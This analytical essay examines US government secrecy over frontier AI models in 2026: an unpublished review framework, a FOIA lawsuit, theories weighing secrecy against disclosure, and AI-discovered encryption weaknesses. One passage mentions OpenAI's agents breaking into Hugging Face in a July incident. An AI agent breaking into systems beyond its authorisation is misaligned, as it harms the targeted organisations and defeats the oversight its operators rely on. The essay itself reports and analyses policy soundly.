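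Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward if the process was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now understood the alternative to the June order's process, since BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of their models. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

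### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI presented three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it gave them only to trusted partners. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government approved all of the roughly 20 partners, and OpenAI did not disclose which organisations they were or even what kind.

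No law obliged OpenAI to wait, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability. It warned that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to Axios.

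OpenAI's release was delayed by twelve days, during which its customers could still use its older models. Such a delay would matter more if every release went through the same stages.

### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework on time but would not describe it. Policymakers had expected to read it, because the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

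The next day, officials went through the text with companies they had invited. Most of what the public knows about the text comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's 30 days, the framework calls for high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses a model. Officials from several agencies join the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

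Leaving out open models makes the system less useful against the danger that prompted it, because a criminal who wants an AI model for hacking can download an open one. The administration may have reasoned that a review before release achieves little when the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would ignore it. But the administration hasn't published its reasons.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Smaller developers complained that companies that were not at the meetings don't know whether their next models will count as covered, or how to become trusted partners. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked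 the White House to publish the text, Semafor reported.

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. That is a good reason to withhold the test tasks, but a poor one to withhold the steps of the review, the names of participating officials or the way a company can contest a decision.

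Allied governments are also uncertain about their access to models. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its release in June. Under the order, American officials get a model before "other trusted partners" do, so if the framework counts foreign institutes as partners, British testers would have to wait until the American ones had finished. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could be partners at all. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

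### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. It told the court that it wanted the unclassified procedure: the text, the terms on which companies take part, the identity of the partners and the legal basis for the review. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold.

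It also argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because officials apply the framework afresh to each new model. For comparison, it cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed reports on what went wrong, but the people now working on that problem could not find out whether the government's review tests for it.

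On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The agencies did provide an index that describes each record, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

- The framework itself is seven pages long. It has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and the date 31 July.
- Another seven-page record is a draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, with a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
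- The other 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a covered model.

The index shows that officials were approving partners from 25 June, more than a month before the framework existed. They withheld the partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that companies propose partners from among their own customers and officials then approve them. Favouritism by officials is somewhat less likely under that arrangement than if they picked the partners themselves, although they could still reject a customer they disliked.

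The only record of the legal basis that the government could identify was a draft written nine days before the President signed the order. If the agencies have a fuller legal justification, they did not list it.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. It invoked the exemption for classified records, although in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Either that official was wrong or the government later classified some or all of it, which classification rules allow even after someone has requested a record. The government also relied on a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it, but it isn't obvious why that law would cover a procedure the government wrote itself. Its use of the exemption for internal advice is also weak, since officials had already gone through the finished text with outside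 companies. The same exemption also covers communications with the president, which may be a better argument for withholding a document produced in the White House.

The claim to confidentiality is stronger for the partners' names. Courts protect customer lists that a company keeps private and hands over in confidence. But a list of the customers whom officials approved is also the record of the officials' decisions that would show whether they treated companies alike.

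The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. The document is still secret, but the suit has so far revealed its title, date and length, and the existence of a list of partners, which legislators and journalists can now ask about.

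### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Five days earlier he had signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's supply chain label.

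The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also look at how companies report breaches and hacks by AI, and at how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

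It reports to the President and his chief of staff, who was Susie Wiles when Trump set it up. Wiles had met Amodei in April to discuss Mythos Preview. On 6 November Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller, the adviser most closely identified with his deportation policy, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?* Even if the review rules stayed the same, a company that had learned in the summer what the White House would accept now had to learn it again.

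Putting the intelligence chief in charge is useful because he can combine what the agencies know about foreign AI programmes and attempts to steal American models. But his agencies keep secrets by habit, and hospitals, banks and software maintainers need to know about frontier AI too.

### A licensing system or a stopgap

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. He thinks OpenAI agreed to wait in June because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. He worries that officials could abuse this power, for example by secretly approving the Republican Party's national committee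 for early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democratic Party's.

On the other reading, the government was improvising in a situation for which it had no tools. A criticism of the June order in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, partly supports this view. It attributes the use of emergency export controls and closed-door pressure to the lack of any trusted, standard process for judging a model's security risks. Anthropic similarly conceded that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. Officials cannot write a good rule about something nobody can yet measure, and publishing a bad one might have bound them to the wrong test for years. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

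This second reading fits June better than it fits the autumn. In June the models were new, the order was ten days old, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. But a stopgap should be replaced by something more settled, and immature methods justify revising a framework often but not keeping it secret. The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, did not publish it, and still withheld all seven pages after Protect Democracy sued them.

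The first reading also needs a qualification. A true licensing system would stop a company that refused to take part, but no developer is known to have refused since the framework took effect, so it is unclear whether this one would. The system also leaves out open models and, apparently, companies with less advanced ones. It is closer to a permission that a handful of American companies think it wise to obtain. Kessler gave them reason to think so when he linked the voluntary process to his department's power to restrict their models.

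An ordinary licensing system would in some ways be easier for developers. An applicant for an export licence can read the rules, several departments review the application, and the applicant can appeal a refusal. Under the 2026 arrangements, a developer has no published standard to meet and no body to appeal to, and the order gives it no right to go to court. It has some bargaining power because the government needs its models and engineers, but that helps OpenAI and Google far more than it would help a new company.

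It will not be clear how the system treats a company that refuses until one does. Legislators may learn more before then. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and from January their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the framework, the partner list and the risk evaluation that Kessler said was behind the June order.

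## The argument that greater threat justifies greater secrecy

People who want the government to keep more secrets about frontier AI usually start from how dangerous the models have become. Lawyers and philosophers worked out the general form of this argument earlier, mostly with war and terrorism in mind. It has four premises:

1. A greater threat raises the harm that disclosure can do, because enemies can do more with what they learn.
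2. A greater threat also raises the cost of delay and of leaks, and oversight brings both.
3. The executive is the best judge of these harms, because it has the intelligence and the experts.
4. The risk that officials will abuse secrecy, or make mistakes under its cover, does not rise as fast as the threat.

If all four are true, secrecy should widen as the threat grows and narrow again when it shrinks.

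### The case for wider secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The simplest kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without details. For example, once people knew that a fission reaction could power a bomb, a capable team could work out the rest. Discussing what everyone already knows can also create a risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An attacker has many ways to do damage and has to search for the best one, so defenders who publicly discuss their worst weakness do part of the search for him.

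These distinctions suggest that secrecy may need to cover more than blueprints. They also explain why the danger grows as the enemy gains better tools, such as AI models that can write exploits.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) make the most developed case for deferring to the executive. In *Terror in the Balance*, they argue that in an emergency the government should have wide latitude to adjust policies and liberties, and that judges should not second-guess it. Part of their case is the trade-off thesis, which Vermeule (2014) later defended against critics in *Security and Liberty*. On a chart of every available policy, with security on one axis and liberty on the other, the frontier is the line of best possible combinations. A government below the line can improve both at once, for example by dropping a search procedure that never catches anyone. A government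 on the line can gain security only by giving up some liberty. Posner and Vermeule think that a reasonably competent government is usually close to the line. When a new threat appears, keeping each liberty means giving up more security than before, so the sensible balance shifts toward security.

The other part is the deference thesis, which Posner (2020) defines in *Deference to the Executive in the United States after September 11* as the view that Congress and the judiciary should defer to the executive's policy judgements during national emergencies. The executive acts faster and knows more about the threat, while legislators and judges are prone to the same fears as everyone else. A common worry is that frightened majorities will turn on minorities with too little political power to protect themselves. Posner and Vermeule answer in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that this is no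 more likely in an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are even worse at correcting it during emergencies.

Most of this work concerns detention and surveillance. It applies to secrecy if openness replaces liberty on the chart, since citizens value openness and a disclosure may reduce security more in a crisis than at other times.

Gabriel Schoenfeld, then a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for secrecy in *Necessary Secrets* (Schoenfeld, 2010). He wrote that he was "incensed" when the *New York Times* revealed secret counterterrorism programmes in 2005 and 2006, including the NSA's wiretapping of Americans without warrants, and he wanted the newspaper prosecuted. The lawyer Frederick Schwarz summarised and criticised his reasons in a review, *Should The New York Times Be Prosecuted for Disclosing Bush Administration Secrets?* (Schwarz, 2010). Schoenfeld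 held that the war on terrorism depended on intelligence, and that intelligence depended on secrecy. He also argued that voters choose the presidents who classify information and the legislators who punish leaks, so an editor who overrides those officials is overriding the voters.

Together, these writers make a case that requires only that officials behave no worse in a crisis than at other times, and that they know more than anyone who might correct them.

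### Weighing the harm against the benefits

The argument concentrates on what enemies gain from a disclosure. But disclosure also helps people who defend themselves, and it lets outsiders find mistakes that officials have made. A government should therefore withhold information only if

A > D + C

where A is the expected harm from adversaries who learn it, D is its value to defenders, and C is its value in correcting official error.

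Suppose the government discovers a new way of attacking hospital networks, and each successful attack costs $10 million (all numbers here are invented). Officials first consider publishing a warning with defensive advice. Attackers would learn a little from it and carry out two extra attacks, so A is $20 million. Hospitals that followed the advice would prevent four attacks, so D is $40 million. Experts might also improve the advice, which is worth another $10 million. The benefits exceed the harm, so officials should publish.

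Officials then consider publishing the method of attack as well. Doing so would lead to five more attacks, and engineers who studied the method would prevent only two. But the government has also paid for a defence that it recommends to every hospital, and anyone who knew the method could test whether that defence was worth the money. Suppose this check is worth $50 million. The five attacks would do $50 million of harm, and the two prevented attacks and the check would bring $70 million in benefits, so officials should still publish.

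Now suppose that better AI models make every attack three times as costly.

| Case | A: harm from adversaries | D: value to defenders | C: value in correcting error | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, before | 20 | 40 | 10 | Publish |
| Warning, attacks three times as costly | 60 | 120 | 30 | Publish |
| Method, before | 50 | 20 | 50 | Publish |
| Method, attacks three times as costly, C unchanged | 150 | 60 | 50 | Withhold |
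| Method, attacks three times as costly, C also tripled | 150 | 60 | 150 | Publish |

The greater threat does not change whether the warning should be kept secret, because it multiplies what defenders save by as much as what attackers destroy. For the method, the effect depends on the kind of mistake that outsiders would find. If the defence works but the government overpaid for it, the value of finding out stays at $50 million. If the defence does not work, each attack it fails to stop does three times as much damage, so finding out is worth three times as much.

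A threat can also grow because more people can attack. If a model let unskilled criminals use the published method, there might be fifty extra attacks instead of five, while the engineers learned no more from it. At the original cost per attack, A would be $500 million and the benefits would still be $70 million, so officials should clearly withhold the method. A rising threat therefore strengthens the case for secrecy only when the harm from adversaries grows faster than the two benefits combined.

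Nobody has real figures for these three terms, and officials can estimate some better than others. Intelligence agencies study what adversaries could do. Hospitals and software maintainers know better than those agencies what a disclosure would let them fix. Hardly anyone can estimate C, since officials who knew of a mistake they had made would already have corrected it or would have a reason to hide it. An official working alone is therefore likely to put C close to zero.

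### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Secrecy has sometimes clearly helped. In 1944 the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy, and German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landing because they expected another one there. Schwarz retells a case from Schoenfeld's book about a congressman, Andrew Jackson May, who learned on a tour of Pacific bases that American submarines were surviving partly because Japanese depth charges exploded too far above them. He said so at a press conference, and the Japanese adjusted their depth charges. The commander of the submarine fleet later estimated that the disclosure led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 lives. That figure is one officer's guess, but Americans didn't need the information for their safety, so even a much smaller loss would have outweighed the value of disclosing it.

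Peter Swire, a law professor, has a model that separates such cases from those in which openness is safer. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that can't both be right in general. Computer experts hold that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers hold that "loose lips sink ships". He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four situations:

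| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy gains nothing | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Swire had earlier used the example of a military base, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). It makes sense for a base to hide its traps, because they work by surprising attackers and the base can tell its own soldiers about them through the chain of command. But a hacker can easily probe a copy of a widely sold program thousands of times and learn something from each failure, so a hidden flaw does not stay hidden for long. The people who need to protect themselves are strangers to one another, and nobody can order them all to install a repair.

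Under this model, whether information belongs in the military square depends on who can discover it unaided and who has to act on it, so a greater threat does not by itself put it there. AI that finds software flaws makes probing even easier, which weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret while making the flaw more dangerous.

Open publication can do measurable harm, though. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that researchers disclosed in full with attacks on flaws they disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets. Swire accepts that secrecy is often more useful than open-source advocates have claimed. But the study compared two ways of disclosing a flaw, so it supports telling the maintainer first but not keeping the flaw secret from everyone.

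Bostrom also thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often no response, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it. The US government faced this problem in 1942, after the *Chicago Tribune* printed details of the Battle of Midway showing that the navy was reading Japanese codes. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation and then dropped it. Schoenfeld suspects it did so partly because a trial would have drawn Japan's attention to the story.

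A disclosure can harm security only if it tells the enemy something new. Before the *Times* published its wiretapping article, President Bush told the paper that if another attack followed there would be "blood on your hands". According to Schwarz, the administration never explained how the article would cause harm. Schoenfeld suggested that terrorists might stop making calls from Islamabad to Detroit once they knew the NSA could listen. Schwarz answered that the NSA could already tap those calls with a warrant from a secret court, under a law that anyone could read. The new information in the article was that the government had stopped asking the court for warrants.

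### Delay, leaks and the emergency room

May's press conference is also evidence that oversight can lead to leaks, since he learned about the depth charges as a member of Congress on an official visit. Every extra reader adds some risk, including within the executive branch. After 2001 American agencies opened more of their files to one another, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst, was able to copy some 250,000 diplomatic cables and give them to WikiLeaks.

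But keeping a secret from overseers does not stop insiders from leaking it. During the Second World War Senator Harry Truman, who ran an inquiry into military contracts, came across huge unexplained spending on the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb. The secretary of war twice persuaded him not to investigate. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb, was passing details to the Soviet Union. The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, which missed even several hints in American newspapers, but keeping Truman uninformed did nothing to prevent the leak to the Soviet Union, which would be the rival in the next conflict.

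The harm from delay is a separate matter, and the law professor Stephen Holmes thinks defenders of executive discretion have misunderstood it. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes 2009) describes how two nurses rushed in to give his comatose daughter a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They took several seconds to do this even though every second counted, because people under pressure fixate, panic and miss things, and a mistake about blood type can kill. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections by two-thirds within three months. In his view, urgency is a reason to follow rules, since people in a hurry have no time to think.

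One objection is that hospitals see the same emergencies every day, whereas an attack like that of 11 September 2001 has no precedent to write rules from. Holmes answers that responders have the same weaknesses each time, even if the danger is new. He adds that people often confuse new threats with urgent ones. If a danger is both new and lasting, as he thought nuclear terrorism was, the useful rule is one about procedure, like a surgeon's rule of getting a second opinion before a major operation.

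The wiretapping case supports him. The 1970s law requiring warrants let officials listen for a short period in an emergency before getting one, and the court almost always approved their requests. The check caused little delay, and Schwarz thinks it probably made officials more careful.

However, Holmes's example shows more about haste than about secrecy. Both nurses were hospital staff working behind a closed door. A government could follow his advice by having a second cleared official check each decision, while telling the public nothing. That may be enough for an operation already under way. But Holmes thinks secrecy and speed probably do more harm than good when officials are still deciding on a policy, because that is when they most need to hear from someone who disagrees.

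### Who judges the harm best

Posner and Vermeule compare a well-informed executive with judges and legislators who know less. Holmes objects that this is the wrong comparison, because an executive acting alone may do better than a court acting alone and still do worse than an executive that has to explain itself to a court. *Foolish Deference* (Huq, 2007), a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, argues that the Bush White House's claims to know best clashed with mounting evidence of negligence.

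"The executive" is also made up of many agencies, which keep secrets from one another. In January 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and within two months it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not start looking for the two men until late August 2001. On 11 September they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that American agencies were organised around a "need to know" inherited from the Cold War, and should move to a "need to share". The FBI had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit, in August 2001 after his flight instructors became suspicious, and the commission thought that publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot.

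The commission had the benefit of hindsight, and a government that publicised every suspicious arrest would ruin many investigations. But the plotters would have learned little from the news except that the government was on the alert, which might have been enough to stop them. An official who considers only what an enemy could learn from a disclosure will overlook the chance that it could deter an attack.

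In *Korematsu v. United States*, the courts deferred to the executive in wartime. In 1942 the army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave their homes on the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder from California, refused to go and was convicted. The government told the Supreme Court that the army had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. The Court accepted this by six votes to three in December 1944.

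The government had evidence to the contrary. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had studied the Japanese American community, reported in January 1942 that no more than about 3 per cent of its members might be dangerous, that the authorities already knew who the most dangerous were, and that officials should judge people as individuals. Edward Ennis, a Justice Department lawyer, learned of the report while preparing a related case in 1943. He warned the solicitor general, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, that keeping quiet about it might be suppressing evidence. The government kept quiet in both cases. Researchers found the government's memos about forty years later, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction. In 2011 the acting solicitor general, Neal Katyal, publicly acknowledged his predecessor's failure to disclose the report.

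The reason for deferring to the executive was that it had better information. In this case the better information came from the part of the executive that lost the argument, and outsiders saw only the army's version. A defender of the deference thesis can fairly say that the Court had doubts of its own and might have ruled the same way if it had seen the report.

*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition, proposes that judges stop deferring whenever they have reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. That would be an improvement, but it would not have helped Korematsu much, because the judges could not know what the government had left out.

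### Whether abuse and error keep pace

The claim that abuse does not rise as fast as the threat is the hardest of the four to test. Schwarz had been chief counsel to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s and found that all six administrations from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had abused their secret powers. This finding gives Posner and Vermeule some support, because abuse that continues through war and peace, under both parties, does not look like a product of emergencies. But it also counts against them, because the abuses went on for decades only as long as the public did not know about them, and each expansion of secrecy made more abuse possible. Even if officials are no worse in a crisis, they do more damage when less of what they do is visible.

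Officials are also careless about what they classify. The main theme of testimony at a December 2010 House hearing on the WikiLeaks disclosures was that the government classifies far too much, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. WL Central's *2010-12-21 WikiLeaks / Espionage Act Hearing* (2010) records that Schoenfeld, one of the witnesses, agreed that there is too much secrecy. Thomas Kean, the Republican who chaired the September 11 commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Erwin Griswold, as solicitor general, told the Supreme Court in 1971 that publishing the Pentagon Papers would endanger the country. Eighteen years later, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat.

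Kean's figure is a rough impression, and many needless secrets only waste effort. The incentives behind them matter more. The defence lawyer Abbe Lowell told the 2010 hearing that people get into trouble for failing to classify something but not for classifying too much (*Testimony of Abbe D. Lowell*). Holmes adds that secrets make the people who hold them feel important, so they overrate both the secrets and the damage that disclosure would do. A greater threat strengthens these incentives, because an official who releases something that later helps an attacker will be blamed for much greater harm, even when the country's interest in disclosure has grown just as much.

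Congress and the courts are supposed to correct such habits. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubts that they can. Judges know too little to contradict officials about what would harm the country. A congressional committee can learn more, but it has to keep the secrets it hears, so voters can't tell whether it is restraining the executive or covering for it. The remaining check is the official who leaks. Leakers may know only some of the facts or bear a grudge, and they often stay anonymous, so nobody can examine their motives. Sagar still concludes that a free country has to tolerate some leaking, because it is the one check the executive does not control.

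His argument shows why an increase in abuse during an emergency would be hard to detect. If officials widened secrecy and abuse increased, most of the evidence would be in the files they had just made secret. But the argument does not prove that abuse rises with the threat, because it holds in quiet times as well as dangerous ones.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a way to limit the problem. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), he argues that a democracy may keep a particular fact secret if citizens and their representatives have been able to debate publicly whether secrets of that kind are justified and on what terms. Unmarked police cars work in roughly this way. Drivers don't know which cars they are, but everyone knows the police have them, and voters could end the practice. Thompson's argument is also the best answer to Schoenfeld's point about elected governments. The public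 had accepted secret wiretaps on the terms Congress wrote into law, but, as Schwarz observes, nobody had voted for a president who would secretly set that law aside.

A drawback of Thompson's condition is that an adversary may learn something from terms precise enough to debate, while terms too vague to help an adversary may permit almost anything. The White House withheld both the benchmark and its framework for reviewing AI models, so Americans could not debate even the terms of the secrecy.

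## Dangerous capabilities: where the case for secrecy is strongest

The argument for wider secrecy is strongest for information that would greatly help an attacker, such as an unpatched software flaw, a way of breaking encryption, a route to a biological weapon or a copy of a model's weights, and weaker for information like the White House's review procedure. Two of its premises are well supported for the dangerous kind, namely that enemies with better tools can do more with what they learn and that every additional reader is another possible leak. But even if information is dangerous, it doesn't follow that officials are the best judges of it or that they won't misuse their control over it.

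Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, because almost nobody needs a copy to prevent harm. It is harder to justify for other dangerous information, because the people who must defend themselves usually don't know the people who hold the secret. It helps to distinguish a method from the fact that the method exists. A locksmith who discovers that a common lock opens with a bent hairpin can tell owners to replace the lock without mentioning the hairpin. Burglars will learn from the warning that the lock is worth studying, an example of Bostrom's idea hazard, but owners can't protect themselves without the warning.

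### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Two forms of encryption protect much of the internet, including online banking and government messages. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which also protects bitcoin, relies on a different hard problem. A powerful enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve both problems. Nobody has built one that powerful yet, but in August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which should resist such a machine.

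On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of these new standards. It had first shown drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers. The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* reports that neither the company nor independent experts saw a practical threat.

The companies had earlier made other findings about encryption already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that in recent months their researchers had separately found weaknesses in this encryption while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Google had also warned the government about its models' progress, according to a Turkish summary of an Axios report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden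 şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*. The three companies told the NSA and CAISI that they could not yet break existing systems but might be close, given enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a Financial Times story, says the agency wanted only small, defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with it. It is unclear who complied, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the two companies appeared to be continuing their tests.

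On 2 December, the NSA told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and called the threat significant. In a second statement, the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security executive who thinks the two statements answer different questions: whether anyone can break encryption today, and whether messages that spies record today will still be secret in ten years.

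Nine large technology companies endorsed the government's advice that evening. One was Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, had already received a briefing. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes a post in which he wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he couldn't yet give all the details.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid", and agreed that the threat was not immediate. His confirmation carries less weight than an outside expert's would. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and had learned of the discovery from the Americans, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). NIST said the same day that it would retire the older standards sooner, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric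 Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The companies issued their own statement last. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the papers of 30 November. They did not disclose the names of the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening the safeguards on their models so that the models would not help anyone develop such attacks.

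### Why the method should stay secret

The case for hiding the method is about as strong as it can be for this discovery. Defenders don't need the method, because the remedy is to move to the new standards whatever the weakness is. Attackers would need it, and they could use it to read old messages as well as new ones. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. Patching a software flaw ends most of its value to an attacker, but upgrading encryption doesn't protect data that has already been copied, such as a medical record taken in 2022.

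There is also a good case for disclosing that a discovery has been made. Mario Gongora of De Montfort University, whose colleague develops post-quantum encryption, writes that organisations accept the need to upgrade and then ask whether it could wait a few more years (Gongora, in *Digital security*). A general warning about quantum computers had not persuaded them to act sooner, but a warning that somebody had found something new might.

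Disclosing the fact does give away part of the method. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that on 2 December the investor Nic Carter reasoned that either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or the NSA was reacting to Anthropic's paper. The companies' statement three days later made the second explanation much less likely. Prince had meanwhile told a questioner to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version common in online finance. A foreign laboratory with a strong model therefore knew roughly where to look, though it would probably have looked there anyway, since these are the most valuable targets in cryptography.

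Small clues also leaked. The organiser of a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which fed rumours that someone had broken RSA, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. A cryptocurrency executive who had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper posted a hash of its title, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* by the blogger thezvi. A hash hides a long description well, but anyone can hash guesses at a short title and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

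### What the secrecy cost

Bitcoin fell from above $59,000 on Wednesday 2 December to $48,260 on Friday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade* reports that digital tokens lost a total of about $170 billion in the 24 hours to Thursday afternoon. The NSA had not mentioned bitcoin, but bitcoin uses elliptic curves, and it has no central authority that could order an upgrade.

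The fall in bitcoin's price doesn't by itself justify secrecy, because if the danger is real, silence would only have let people keep buying at too high a price. But the vagueness did separate harm, because investors couldn't tell whether the weakness was small or fatal. A staggered disclosure also lets anyone briefed early trade on the information.

Critics of the secrecy have mostly attacked Anthropic's handling of the paper it did publish. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long" because it had no immediate effect on online security (The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the rumours and hype more than the secrecy. She notes that cryptographers who formed a review group to give calm advice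 set off more speculation just by announcing it.

Murray's complaint is stronger in hindsight than it was in November. Somebody had to establish that the result was harmless, and outside cryptographers could do that only if they saw it before the public did. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it announced attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher for stored data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Across the three cases, the company withheld more as the danger to working systems grew, which is sensible.

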